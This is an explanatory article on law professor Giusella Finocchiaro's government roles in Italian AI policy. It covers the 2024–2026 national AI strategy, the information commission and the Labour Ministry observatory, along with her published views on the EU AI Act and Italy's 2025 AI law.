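# Giusella Finocchiaro and Italy's National AI Strategy, 2024–2026

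## Who wrote the strategy, and which government bodies Finocchiaro sat on

Italy's national AI strategy for 2024–2026 (*Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024–2026*) is the government's plan for AI in research, public administration, business and education. A committee of fourteen experts wrote it at the Department for Digital Transformation, part of the prime minister's office, and the full text came out on 22 July 2024. Giusella Finocchiaro, a law professor at the University of Bologna who specialises in the internet and AI, is not on either official list of the committee's members, published in November 2023 and July 2024. She sat on another government commission on AI, which is easy to mix up with the strategy committee because the two started work within weeks of each other in different departments of the same office.

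Finocchiaro holds a chair in private law and in the law of the internet and AI. According to the Università di Bologna's *Professoressa Giusella Finocchiaro*, a one-page biography, she chaired the electronic commerce group of UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, from 2014 to 2022. She also worked on digital assets at UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that tries to bring countries' private law closer together. In Italy she chaired the commission that drafted, for the Ministry of Justice, the decree adapting national law to the EU's data protection regulation. That job resembles the one Italy later faced with AI, since in both cases a European regulation applied directly and national law had to fit around it. She founded a law firm with offices in Milan and Bologna, and in 2024 she published two books on AI law, *Diritto dell'intelligenza artificiale* and *Intelligenza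 Artificiale. Quali Regole?*

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, ten days after the strategy came out. It applies in every member state without being transposed into national law. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed rules for "high-risk" systems (software that screens job applicants, for example) and requires transparency for some others. Each state must choose at least one notifying authority to designate the bodies that check whether AI systems comply, and at least one market surveillance authority to police the systems on sale.

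Two existing agencies became Italy's national AI authorities in 2025. AgID, the Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale, dates from 2012 and is responsible for digital public services. ACN, the Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale, is the government's cybersecurity agency. The data protection and communications regulators kept their own powers (Senato della Repubblica, 2025).

The two relevant departments are both part of the Presidency of the Council of Ministers (the prime minister's office), and each answers to an undersecretary, roughly a junior minister. Alessio Butti of Fratelli d'Italia oversees the Department for Digital Transformation. Alberto Barachini of Forza Italia oversees the Department for Information and Publishing, which deals with the press.

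### The strategy committee

The new strategy began as a revision of an old one. Docs Italia's *Programma Strategico* is the text of the 2022–2024 programme, which had six objectives, eleven priority sectors and three areas of intervention. On 6 July 2023, with half its term still to run, the government's Interministerial Committee for the Digital Transition decided to revise it. A prime ministerial decree of 13 October 2023 then created the strategy committee, in direct support of Butti. The Court of Auditors registered the decree on 3 November, and on 7 November AgID's director general laid down how the committee's technical secretariat would work. (The dates come from a decree of May 2026 in which the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri set up a successor committee. Finocchiaro is not on that one either.)

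The government presented the committee to the press in Rome on 9 November. AgID's press release for the event, *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), lists thirteen names.

| Member | Post in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Gianluigi Greco (coordinator) | Professor of computer science, University of Calabria; president of AIxIA, the Italian association for AI |
| Viviana Acquaviva | Astrophysicist, City University of New York |
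| Paolo Benanti | Professor, Pontifical Gregorian University; adviser to Pope Francis on AI |
| Guido Boella | Vice-rector, University of Turin |
| Marco Camisani Calzolari | Science communicator |
| Virginio Cantoni | Professor emeritus, University of Pavia |
| Maria Chiara Carrozza | President of the CNR, the national research council |
| Rita Cucchiara | Engineering department, University of Modena and Reggio Emilia |
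| Agostino La Bella | Professor of engineering management, University of Rome Tor Vergata |
| Silvestro Micera | École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne |
| Giuliano Noci | Professor of strategy and marketing, Politecnico di Milano |
| Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta | Professor of constitutional law, University of Milan-Bicocca; practising lawyer |
| Ranieri Razzante | Teaches money-laundering risk management at Bologna and cybersecurity rules at Suor Orsola Benincasa, Naples |

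The government expected the strategy at the start of 2024, but it took until July. By then the committee had a fourteenth member, Antonio Teti. AgID's *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024) lists him after the original thirteen but does not give his post or the date he joined.

Most of the committee's members were scientists and engineers. Raffiotta is the only one AgID described as a lawyer, and his field is constitutional law. Razzante also teaches about rules, specifically those on money laundering and cybersecurity. Razzante is the only member with a listed post at Bologna, Finocchiaro's university. Going by these descriptions, nobody on the committee held a chair in her subjects, private law and internet law.

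AgID's technical secretariat helped the fourteen experts organise their activities and draft their documents, so some of the wording may come from agency staff, whom neither press release names. AgID, which was in a position to know, credits the text to the committee of experts and gives its own secretariat a supporting role. In a 2026 decree, however, the Labour Ministry cited the strategy as a document issued by AgID.

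### The information commission

Finocchiaro did join the Commission on AI for Information, which Barachini's department set up to study AI's effects on journalism and publishing. The press nicknamed it the "algorithms commission". She was a member from the start. *AI and media*, a short notice on the website of her firm, Studio Legale Finocchiaro, lists her as a member under the chairmanship of Giuliano Amato, a former prime minister, with work due to begin on 24 October. The notice is undated, but Amato resigned in January 2024, so the year must be 2023. That puts the commission's first meeting eleven days after the decree creating the strategy committee.

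Amato stepped down on 5 January 2024, after Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni remarked at her end-of-year press conference that his appointment had not been her initiative. The same day, Barachini announced that the new chair would be Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan theologian and ethicist who was already on the strategy committee (ANSA, *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission*, 2024).

Two weeks later, Benanti described the commission's remit to the parliamentary committee that oversees public broadcasting, calling the field "very vertical and very specific" (Commissione parlamentare Vigilanza Rai, *Resoconto stenografico n. 31*, 2024). The commission had begun by listening to journalists, publishers and technology companies, and three worries emerged: whether newsrooms would still need journalists, whether publishers could still afford to pay them, and what to do about technology giants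 that behave like publishers without legally being publishers. He described the commission's product as a draft meant only to show politicians the situation and their options.

The draft became the *Relazione sull'attività svolta*, an early 2024 report to the government by the Commissione intelligenza artificiale per l'informazione. Between November and January, the commission had heard from the newspaper publishers' federation, the journalists' union and professional order, Google, Meta, Microsoft and one journalist.

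The commission's most concrete proposal concerned copyright. The version of the AI Act then under discussion would require companies that build general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The commission wanted Italy to go further and legally require developers to keep an up-to-date register of the copyrighted news content used in training. The duty would extend to others in the supply chain, probably including organisations that only use AI systems. The commission reasoned that publishers can enforce their rights only if they can find out whether their articles were used, which at present only the developers know. It also suggested a standard clause, like "all rights reserved", that publishers could use to keep their work out of training data. It said it did not want a mass withdrawal of content, which would make the models worse, and hoped for a market in licences.

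To address fake and machine-made content, the commission proposed certifying human work, because AI text is hard to detect after the fact. The work would carry a digital signature and a timestamp that any reader could check, possibly on a blockchain.

The information commission's last proposal went well beyond the press. The commission argued that none of its measures would work without a national AI authority or agency, and it urged the government to designate one at once, before the AI Act made this compulsory. Spain had already done so. The new body would need people with a strong grounding in the hard sciences and would have to coordinate all the existing regulators whose work touches on AI. The strategy committee was considering the same question of governance.

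It is impossible to tell how much of this was Finocchiaro's own, because the report presents its proposals as the commission's. Some of them apparently went into the government's AI bill. In October 2024, when the bill was before the Senate, Barachini told Adnkronos, an Italian news agency, that the report had gone into it, and he mentioned copyright, transparency for AI-made content and a new deepfake offence. Barachini had set up the commission and had every reason to emphasize its influence, but Creatori di Futuro's *La fabbrica AI di San Pietro* also describes the two departments discussing the bill, particularly copyright. The best-documented link between Finocchiaro's government work and Italian AI law is therefore this commission's connection to the bill, rather than the strategy.

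The two bodies are easy to confuse, and the confusion began early. Walter Ferri, in L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Algoritmi*, felt he had to explain that the algorithms commission did not answer to the Department for Digital Transformation. He complained that Butti's group had similar themes and aims, and wondered what Benanti would do with a seat on both. Short biographies add to the confusion. The speaker's note in the Festival dell'Economia's *Professions and justice at the test of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Finocchiaro as a member of "the AI Commission" of the prime minister's office. Both bodies belonged to that office, so a reader could easily take this for the committee that wrote the strategy. The Bologna biography gives the full title, which is that of the information commission.

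### The Labour Ministry's observatory

Her other, more recent government post on AI is with the observatory on the adoption of AI at work. Italy's AI law of September 2025 provided for the observatory, and the Ministero del Lavoro e delle Politiche Sociali (2025) created it by decree on 15 December 2025. Its tasks are to define a strategy for AI in the workplace, monitor the effects on the labour market and identify the sectors most exposed. It has four technical committees for the expert work, a steering committee, an ethics commission and a council of unions and employers.

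The Ministero del Lavoro e delle Politiche Sociali's *D.M. N.51/2026* (2026) appoints the members of the four committees. Finocchiaro has an unpaid three-year term on the committee for working conditions and workers' rights, which looks at high-risk systems under the AI Act and at how labour law should respond when employers use AI to manage and monitor their staff. The available copy of the decree doesn't show the day, but Prima Pagina News' *Intelligenza Artificiale e Lavoro* (2026) reports that the minister, Marina Calderone, promised on Friday 27 February to sign the appointments on Monday, which suggests it was signed on 2 March 2026.

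One of the four committees was set up to write an AI strategy, which could cause a second mix-up, but that strategy covers only the workplace and Finocchiaro is not on that committee. Two members of the national strategy committee, Noci and Teti, sit on a third committee, which follows the labour market. Each committee must report to the steering committee at least every six months, so the first report from Finocchiaro's committee was due around September 2026, two years too late to affect the 2024–2026 strategy.

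### Whether she advised the committee

No primary source cited above shows Finocchiaro giving evidence to the strategy committee or advising it, which she could have done without being a member. AgID's two press releases mention no outside experts the committee heard, and her two official biographies mention no work for it.

This silence is weaker evidence than the membership lists. The successor committee of 2026 may hold hearings and ask outside bodies for free studies, and its members must keep its proceedings confidential. If the 2023 committee worked on similar terms, an expert could have helped it without any public record. Benanti is the obvious informal channel, since he chaired one body while sitting on the other for the six months before the strategy appeared, and the lists can't rule out a conversation.

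A formal advisory role seems less likely, mainly because her Bologna biography doesn't mention one. It lists her seat on the Labour Ministry's observatory, so it would be odd for it to omit an official part in the national strategy. The older and less complete biography, *Professoressa Giusella Finocchiaro*, on the website of the Dipartimento per l'informazione e l'editoria, doesn't mention the strategy either. That is weak evidence, because it also omits her place on the information commission, which the same department runs.

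## What the strategy recommends on regulation and governance

The strategy covers regulation only briefly, in one entry in a list of risks and in a one-page closing chapter. The rest of the committee's thinking on governance is in its proposal for a public Foundation for AI. AgID's English version, *Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024-2026*, contains some errors (an action on large AI models becomes the "Design of Italian Large Molecule Manufacturers"), so it is safer to rely on the Italian text where the wording matters.

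The plan has 27 actions. Six concern research, six public administration, five enterprises and seven training. The other three support all four areas: a national registry of datasets and AI models, stronger communication networks, and the Foundation, which would coordinate the plan and monitor its results. The committee wanted quick results in public administration and business, and planned for research over a longer period.

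### The six risks

The committee largely left the general dangers of AI to EU law. It focused on what could go wrong with Italy's own plan, so the first risk on its list is doing too little. Italy has been slow to take up information technology, and the committee thought a timid approach would waste money and make the country less competitive. It counted buying foreign systems and building interfaces on top of them as a form of "non-action", and wanted Italy to develop its own technology.

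The second risk, cultural homogenisation, follows from the first. Most generative AI comes from abroad and may reproduce ideas and values that differ from Italian or European ones. In response, the committee proposed promoting models that respect ethics and the law, particularly for public services.

The third risk is national over-regulation, and the fourth is the risk to work. The committee admitted that studies disagree about the fourth, but it thought the catastrophic long-term scenarios were probably unreliable and expected new skills to replace old ones in the medium term. Because the strategy would speed up this change, the committee hoped retraining would help. It also worried that a badly run programme could widen the digital divide between regions, so training had to be open to people everywhere in the country.

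The last risk was that the strategy wouldn't work. AI changes quickly enough to make even careful plans obsolete, and Italy would have to manage many actions at once. As a safeguard, the committee promised to set up a coordination mechanism and to give every action an indicator and a target.

### The argument against more national rules

The argument about over-regulation starts from the number of European laws that already affect AI. Some concern data: the GDPR on personal data, the Data Act and the Data Governance Act on using and sharing data, and the NIS rules on cybersecurity. Others govern digital service providers, including the Digital Markets Act for the largest platforms, the Digital Services Act for online content, and the rules on European digital identity. Several were already in force, and the AI Act was about to be added.

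The committee wanted the AI Act to give producers and users simple, certain rules that were the same across the EU. It therefore argued that Italy should avoid building "ulteriori sovrastrutture normative" (further regulatory superstructures; AgID, *Strategia Italiana per l’Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026*) and should promote the Act through guidelines and simple procedures suited to businesses and citizens. The committee doesn't say what harm extra national rules would do, but presumably they would give Italian firms one more set of rules to follow and make the common European framework less useful to them.

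This softer approach would include three sets of guidelines for public bodies, on adopting, buying and developing AI. The committee saw the cost of compliance as a barrier to companies entering the market, so it proposed grants or free advice to help with certification, especially for high-risk systems. It also proposed helping small firms use regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings for developing and testing AI.

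The committee wanted binding conditions only for publicly funded AI projects. Each project would have to report its datasets and models to the national registry. Developers of Italian foundation models (large general models that others can adapt) would also have to be open about their training data, protect authors' rights and make AI-generated content traceable, for example by watermarking. An ethics committee would supervise each of these projects.

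The information commission, on which Finocchiaro sat, wanted more national law than the strategy committee did, and proposed a compulsory register of news content used in training. The strategy committee wanted rights holders to receive fair compensation when someone used their material commercially through the national registry. The two proposals don't strictly conflict, since one addresses a specific problem in publishing and the other covers a public database. But the strategy's reluctance to add national rules is not evidence that the commission, or Finocchiaro herself, shared it.

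### One agency for supervision and notification

In the closing chapter, the committee considered who should apply the AI Act in Italy. The Act requires national authorities to enforce its rules on AI systems (supervision) and to oversee the outside bodies that certify some high-risk ones (notification).

The committee proposed a single Italian agency for both functions. It read the Act as requiring such a body to have strong technical expertise and to be established by national law, so even in the committee's view Italy needed some legislation.

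The committee wrote more about how the agency would help companies than about how it would police them, and gave no detail on inspections or penalties. The agency would be the main point of contact for anyone developing, distributing or adopting AI, and would help them understand European and national law. The chapter doesn't discuss whether companies would speak freely to an adviser that could later investigate them.

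The agency would also have to guide companies through the areas where the AI Act overlaps with the work of existing regulators.

| Area | Existing regulator |
|---|---|
| Personal data | Garante privacy, the data protection authority |
| Consumer protection and digital markets | AGCM, the competition authority |
| Harmful online content | AGCOM, the communications authority |
| Banking and finance | European Central Bank, Bank of Italy and Consob, the stock market regulator |

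The committee again complained about over-regulation, this time meaning the number of overlapping laws and regulators Italy already had, most of them applying EU law. A new agency would help only if it could get the existing regulators to agree on a common position, and the committee gave it no power to settle disputes between them. Without that power, the agency might just be one more office for companies to deal with.

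The committee wanted the agency to work closely with ACN, the cybersecurity agency, through formal agreements, for example to decide who is responsible for a cyberattack that uses AI tools. But it insisted that the two remain separate and independent, because they apply different bodies of law and European legislators had given them distinct and highly specialised functions.

The chapter does not address independence from the government, which is separate from independence from ACN. The word "agency" matters because an Italian agency works under a minister's direction and the government appoints its head, whereas an independent authority takes no political direction and the government cannot annul its decisions. d’Albergo and Giovanelli (2025), in *Politiche dell’intelligenza artificiale*, describe a dispute over which model to use. The Garante, the parliamentary opposition and digital rights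 groups preferred an independent authority. In March 2024 the Garante wrote to Parliament and the government that the AI Act required independence and impartiality, and pointed to its own experience with generative AI and facial recognition.

The strategy, published four months later, recommended an agency, but the committee did not answer the Garante's arguments. It may have written the chapter before the Garante made them. The committee also left open whether the agency would be a new body. Its reasoning rules out ACN but would fit AgID, whose secretariat had helped draft the text.

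### The Foundation for AI

The Foundation (action A.3) would carry out the strategy, while the agency dealt with the law. The committee suggested placing the Foundation under the direct control of the prime minister's office. The Foundation would manage a fund that paid for the actions and might later earn some income from them. It would also run the national registry of datasets and models and control a network of local "facilitators" helping small firms adopt AI.

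As coordinator, the Foundation would set an agenda for skills and products, promote AI to small businesses and decide how to certify companies' digital skills. It would also coordinate the assessment of projects applying for funding and publish a yearly forecast of how businesses and public bodies would use AI. Finally, it would help companies comply with the rules through guidelines and examples of good practice. That is close to what the agency would do, and the committee addressed the overlap only by asking for "close synergy" between the two.

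The Foundation would also monitor the strategy, so it would largely be judging its own work. It would report on progress each year with help from a panel of experts, who would use the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a facilitator's summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. After several rounds, their views should move towards a common judgment. Anonymity makes it easier for people to change their minds or disagree with someone more senior, but the Foundation would still write the final report.

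The panel would look at indicators for each area and at a few "flagship" projects. The training indicators include the number of degree courses outside computing that teach AI, the number of new doctoral students and a survey of what the public knows about AI. The research indicators include scientific publications, and the business indicators include AI adoption by small firms and the number of start-ups. The committee thought a specific measure for the whole of public administration would be difficult and expensive, so it chose two flagship projects instead.

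The committee wrote that every action already had a quantitative indicator and a target value, but the published pages on the individual actions contain only descriptions. The closest they come to a target is probably a call for at least 40 scholarships a year for each of five doctoral programmes. The published text therefore lacks the safeguard against the sixth risk, that the strategy wouldn't work.

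Some action numbers in the monitoring chapter also look wrong. The committee proposed to judge action PA.5 by citizens' access to services, which is the subject of PA.4, and PA.6 by the efficiency of administrative procedures, which is the subject of PA.5. PA.6 is about training officials. Most likely someone renumbered the actions during drafting and didn't update the monitoring chapter.

The committee chose to measure only effectiveness, meaning whether an action reaches its goal. It acknowledged that comparing results with costs, or with what the same money might have achieved elsewhere, would be more ambitious, but left these comparisons out because they would require "value judgments not strictly related to the strategy". This reason isn't very convincing, since choosing 27 actions already involves judgments about what is worth paying for. Measuring only effectiveness also means that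 a training scheme could meet its target at several times the necessary cost and still count as a success.

The committee named no sum for the Foundation's fund either, although it cited Germany's €500 million and Britain's €100 million investments in foundation models. The committee had intended the Foundation to implement and monitor the strategy, but the Department for Digital Transformation does this through AgID, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*.

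### An older text than its date suggests

AgID released the full strategy a few days after the EU published the AI Act, but the committee had worked from drafts of the Act. The strategy refers to the "current versions" of the regulation and links in a footnote to the European Commission's original 2021 proposal. It cites article 59 for the national authorities, but the final Act covers them in article 70. The *Relazione tecnica* (2026), a technical report on a draft Italian decree, cites article 70 as the basis for appointing the notifying authority.

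This seems inconsistent with the decree of May 2026, in which the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri stated that the strategy had been updated after the AI Act was approved. Both could be true, since the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and an update later that spring would have followed the approval. But whoever revised the text evidently didn't bring the chapter on regulation up to date.

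Much of the content was ready by the spring. AgID's executive summary from April, *Strategia Italiana per l’Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024), opens with the same sentences as the "general vision" in the July text. In *Italy’s AI Strategy for 2024-2026*, an article on the law firm DLA Piper's blog, Lusardi and Faranda noted that this summary mentions the Foundation, and they described the government's AI bill as still to come.

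The old article numbers make little difference to the agency proposal, because the final Act kept both supervision and notification. A more serious problem is that the chapter on regulation doesn't mention the Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the duties of companies that build them. The committee had named generative AI as one of its main reasons for replacing the previous strategy.

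When the strategy came out in July with its warning about over-regulation, the AI bill had been before the Senate for about two months. In AgID's accompanying announcement, Alessio Butti, the undersecretary responsible, thanked the experts for supporting the government's work on "national legislation and policies on AI". The government thus presented advice against additional national rules as a contribution to a new national law.

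One way to reconcile the two is to read the warning narrowly. Under the Italian wording, the government should avoid further layers of rules "nella definizione delle azioni strategiche", when defining the strategic actions. Strictly, that covers the measures in the strategy, not everything Parliament might do. A law appointing the national authorities would fit with it, since the committee thought one necessary.

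But the bill went further. d'Albergo and Giovanelli describe it as an attempt to legislate on matters the AI Act left open, with provisions on health, work, justice, public administration and national security. They also point to a preference in public purchasing for AI services that keep strategic data in Italian data centres. Such rules seem hard to reconcile with the committee's advice to promote the AI Act through guidelines. The committee may not have known what the bill would contain when it wrote the warning, but the government published the warning anyway.

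### Published criticism

The most developed criticism also comes from the political sociologists d'Albergo and Giovanelli. They see the strategy as part of an effort by Giorgia Meloni's government to "sovereignise" AI, meaning to claim national control over a field that the EU largely regulates. The list of six risks is important evidence for them because the earlier strategies had no such list, and this one turns general worries about AI into threats to Italy in particular.

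They doubt that this independence is real. The most advanced Italian language models, such as Sapienza University's Minerva, rely on the Leonardo supercomputer, which the EU helped pay for. In 2024 the state-backed investment bank Cassa Depositi e Prestiti launched a €500 million AI fund, which they describe as the strategy's source of investment. In October the bank signed an agreement that would let OpenAI invest in Italian start-ups through the fund. So the government was seeking national autonomy partly through the large American companies that the committee feared Italy would come to depend on.

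This interpretation works well for the first two risks, non-action and homogenisation, which are largely about reliance on foreign technology. It works less well for over-regulation, because the strategy advises Italy to add nothing to a European law and to help people comply with it. A committee that wanted to take power back from Brussels would be unlikely to advise that. The bill supports this interpretation better than the strategy does.

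La Foresta (2026), in *Strategie e narrazioni pubbliche per l'intelligenza artificiale*, compared the AI strategies of six EU countries. She found a tension in Italy's strategy between the language of ethics and the language of competitiveness and technological leadership. She also measured how closely each strategy's vocabulary matched that of the AI Act, giving more weight to words that are common in one document but rare in the others. Italy and Poland ranked below Finland and the Netherlands and above Romania and Bulgaria.

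The tension is easy to find in the text, but the scores deserve less confidence, because two documents can share a vocabulary and recommend opposite things. La Foresta also writes that she processed the data with "controlled variability" to give a meaningful and differentiated picture, but she does not make clear how this affected the results. She lists the 2024 strategy among her sources but elsewhere dates the Italian strategy to 2021.

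She also judges Italy's strategy to be only moderately effective, and blames institutional discontinuity. That explanation is plausible because Italy kept replacing its AI plans. But one of her main pieces of evidence is Italy's 32nd place in a 2023 index of governments' readiness for AI, which predates the 2024–2026 strategy and so can't show whether it worked.

The committee does not appear to have replied publicly to either critique. The closest thing to a defence is an earlier statement by its coordinator, Gianluigi Greco, in AgID's launch announcement. He described AI as a concrete driver of development and said the strategy would promote transparent, reliable systems in line with Italian values.

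## What Finocchiaro has said about AI rules in Europe and Italy, 2022–2026

Finocchiaro's main complaint about European AI law has changed little since 2022. She thinks it gives companies a lot of paperwork and people few new ways to defend their rights. She has been kinder to Italy's own AI law, although two scholars of EU law thought the bill behind it was unnecessary and partly in conflict with the AI Act. This account of her views is based on her articles and on reviews of her 2024 book. It doesn't cover the written submission on the AI bill that she sent to two committees of the Chamber of Deputies in May 2025, which may discuss the bill's individual provisions in more detail.

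### The 2022 article

Finocchiaro (2022), in *La regolazione dell'intelligenza artificiale*, began by asking what a law on AI would regulate. She thought AI was hard to define and preferred Alan Turing's approach, under which we can call a machine's process intelligent if we would call it intelligent when a person does it. Many processes could qualify, which makes the subject very broad. She also warned lawyers that "intelligence" is a metaphor. Anyone who forgets this may start treating software as a legal person without having argued for it.

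Legislators can write rules for all AI or only for particular uses, such as in medicine or finance. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act took the first approach, while some international organisations preferred the second. Finocchiaro described a workshop held in Rome in May 2019 by UNIDROIT and UNCITRAL, the two private and trade law bodies she has worked with. The participants concluded that lawmakers should adapt existing law to the new technologies and add a few simple rules where these would help the technology develop. Liability for damage caused by AI was one of the few areas where they wanted legislation. Finocchiaro thinks the choice depends on whether the law is meant to set new rules for a new phenomenon or only to remove the legal obstacles to using it.

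She explained the EU's choice partly by geopolitics. The Commission wrote that it wanted to preserve Europe's technological leadership, but she pointed out that Europe had no such lead in AI. She cited figures that put the United States and China's share of the world's yearly investment in AI and blockchain at 80%, and Europe's at 7%. So Europe competed on rules instead and hoped that other regions would adopt them (the "Brussels effect"). The draft covered foreign companies if people in the EU used the output of their systems. She saw a second purpose in preventing a patchwork of national rules within the EU. *Strumenti e consapevolezza necessari per proteggere i diritti degli europei* (2023), an interview on her firm's website, repeats the point about competing on rules and rejects the idea of stopping innovation.

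Finocchiaro first criticised the draft AI Act for being rigid. Under the GDPR's principle of accountability, an organisation that handles personal data assesses its own risks, chooses suitable safeguards and must be able to show that it has done so. In the draft AI Act, lawmakers instead decided which systems were high-risk and what companies had to do about them. Finocchiaro feared that Europe would regulate future AI based on what AI looked like at the time. She soon turned out to be partly right, because the final Act needed rules for general-purpose models that the 2021 draft had lacked.

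She also objected to the cost of compliance, since companies would have to write plans, obtain certificates, send notifications and keep documents. Large companies could presumably cope, but she worried about the small firms, start-ups and researchers typical of Italy. The draft reduced some certification fees for small providers, but she didn't think this was enough. She overstated the problem a little when she wrote that companies would bear these costs whatever kind of AI they used. As she explained in her own summary of the draft, most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems, while low-risk ones mainly had to meet transparency rules.

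Her main criticism was that the draft often mentioned dignity, non-discrimination and data protection but gave individuals and groups no new tools to enforce these rights. Someone harmed by an AI system would mostly have to rely on existing GDPR rights, such as seeing their data or having it deleted. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but it dealt only with the burden of proof in fault-based claims. Finocchiaro thought the AI Act was essentially an administrative framework for putting products on the market, and that private standards bodies would have to fill in much of the detail.

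Finocchiaro wanted less paperwork, but she also wanted new EU law that would set a general model of liability for damage caused by AI, let data flow to AI systems while respecting fundamental rights, and provide quick remedies for discrimination.

The European Parliament's vote on the AI Act in June 2023 did not reassure Finocchiaro. In *Intelligenza artificiale e diritti individuali a perimetro ancora incerto* (2023), she, Paolucci and Pollicino compared Europe's hurry to regulate AI to a gold rush and warned that not everything that glittered was gold.

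### The 2024 book

Finocchiaro's *Intelligenza artificiale. Quali regole?* is a short book for general readers. In a largely approving review, *I.A.: il “complesso di Frankenstein” e l’urgenza di regolare*, Scalera (2024) says the book starts from people's fear that technology will dominate them, which leads them to call for new rules to calm themselves. The vocabulary of AI makes the fear worse, because words like "oracle", "hallucination" and "spell" (for a prompt that gets around a chatbot's restrictions) make software sound mysterious.

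The book returns to liability. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" who would pay for the damage they caused. According to Scalera, Finocchiaro thinks this would complicate the law without settling the main question of how to divide responsibility among the people involved. One option is to extend accountability, so that whoever benefits most from an AI system must take the measures needed to avoid harm. The AI Act mostly requires providers of high-risk systems to meet the conditions for certification, which doesn't help someone seeking compensation.

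In the book, Finocchiaro repeats her objections that the Act is too rigid and treats firms of different sizes alike. She also warns that Europe could make its AI market more bureaucratic without protecting rights any better, and could cut itself off from other legal systems. She wants more international cooperation, including on legislation.

Della Morte (2024), in a review also titled *Intelligenza artificiale. Quali regole?*, thought the best part of the book was its discussion of what to regulate and how. He picked out her observation that the AI Act is presented as covering AI in general but in practice regulates specific applications, because so much depends on each one's risk class. He also liked her argument that general regulation of AI should move "from rules to principles", such as transparency, non-discrimination and human oversight, which are broader and more flexible than detailed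 rules.

Della Morte agreed with Finocchiaro on nearly everything, and the magazine that ran his review belongs to the book's publisher, so the review isn't much of a test of her views. One difficulty with principles is that someone has to decide what they mean in each case. Della Morte's example was Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what to remove from Facebook and Instagram. Such a panel can apply principles flexibly, but it is very different from the quick legal remedies Finocchiaro asked for in 2022.

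### How much room the AI Act leaves Italy

When Italy's AI law came out in September 2025, Finocchiaro (2025) wrote in *Italian law is moving towards simplification, especially in the health sector* that the AI Act had left two main questions to national legislators: governance, including the choice of authorities, and sandboxes. She called sandboxes a great opportunity for industry, universities and researchers to work together on testing AI systems and the rules for them.

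On governance, she only listed the authorities, including ACN and AgID, and took no side in the dispute over whether they should be independent of the government.

She was more enthusiastic about two additions in the Italian law. The first makes it easier to use personal data for AI research in healthcare, since researchers may now be able to rely on the public interest as their legal basis. She had asked for something similar in 2022, but from the EU. Despite the article's title, she called the change an opening and "not yet a simplification".

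The second addition was a deepfake offence, which she said "Commission Ia of which I am a member" had proposed. Barachini, who set up the information commission, had said the same, but neither is an independent source.

She also welcomed the principle, which she thought the law merely reaffirmed, that doctors, lawyers and judges may use AI but must supervise it and remain responsible for the result. Her view on this point is the hardest to reconcile with that of the EU lawyers who had studied the bill.

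The European Commission had already objected to parts of an earlier version. A 2015 EU directive requires governments to send draft technical rules to the Commission and wait at least three months before adopting them. Italy sent the AI bill on 2 August 2024. On 4 November the Commission replied with a "detailed opinion", a formal warning that a draft may conflict with EU law. A government that ignores such an opinion risks infringement proceedings.

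Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, analysed the opinion and added her own objections. Agrati (2025), in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, then examined the changes Parliament had made by June 2025.

| Provision in the bill | Original text | Who objected | Text by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 5, public purchasing | Public bodies should favour AI suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italian data centres | Commission | They "may" favour suppliers that keep "strategic" data in Italy |
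| Art. 23, AI-made content | Broadcasts must show an "IA" mark at the start and end; video platforms must let users flag AI content | Commission | None: the Senate removed the article |
| Art. 2, definition of an AI model | Broader than the AI Act's | Burelli | Refers to the AI Act |
| Art. 7, healthcare | Patients must receive information on the benefits of AI and the logic of its decisions | Burelli | Patients have a right to know that AI is in use |
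| Art. 14, courts | Courts may use AI only to organise work and do legal research | Burelli | Judges keep all decisions on law, facts and evidence |

Both scholars learned of the opinion through an annex to a record of the Chamber of Deputies. Agrati also relied on Burelli for the Commission's reasons, at least some of which Burelli had presented as her own analysis. The Commission's reasons are therefore less clear than which provisions it challenged. The procedure covers only technical rules, so the Commission's silence on the rest of the bill doesn't mean it approved.

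The labelling rules in article 23 were stricter than the AI Act, which requires companies to make AI-generated content detectable but doesn't require an "IA" mark at the start and end of a broadcast. Barachini was probably referring to these rules when he credited the information commission with the bill's transparency provisions. If so, one of the information commission's ideas was dropped partly because of the European Commission's opinion, while the deepfake offence was kept.

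Italy could breach EU law even where it only repeated the AI Act. Since a 1973 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice has not let member states re-enact a directly applicable regulation as national law, because a national copy can hide the rule's European origin and leave people unsure which text to follow. According to Agrati, national measures are acceptable only if they don't obstruct the regulation, don't disguise its origin and stay within the discretion it gives member states.

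The provisions on governance and sandboxes easily pass this test, at least in principle, because the AI Act requires member states to deal with both. The rules on doctors, lawyers and judges are more doubtful. Finocchiaro praised the law for reaffirming a principle, but on the stricter view, reaffirming European rules in a national law can be a fault. The original bill also restricted AI in courts and the professions whatever the level of risk, whereas the AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Agrati thought Parliament's changes had made both rules more permissive.

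The strict view also has a weakness, since Burelli herself acknowledged that the AI Act leaves states room in several areas and may not fully harmonise the law. A rule that a judge must decide the case concerns the duties of judges as much as AI, so it doesn't obviously interfere with a regulation on AI systems. Finocchiaro's reading seems reasonable here, at least for the softened text.

The two scholars also doubted that Italy needed the bill. Burelli thought that even a version without conflicts would be superfluous, at least in the parts she examined, and that its purpose was mainly political. Agrati noted that the European Commission still had to adopt many of the measures implementing the AI Act, so an early Italian law might be out of date almost at once. She expected officials to apply the Italian text first because it was more familiar, even where it conflicted with European law.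 Another worry was that the new wording still invited public bodies to prefer Italian data centres when purchasing. Some senators had proposed a simple solution, which was to add data centres in other EU countries.

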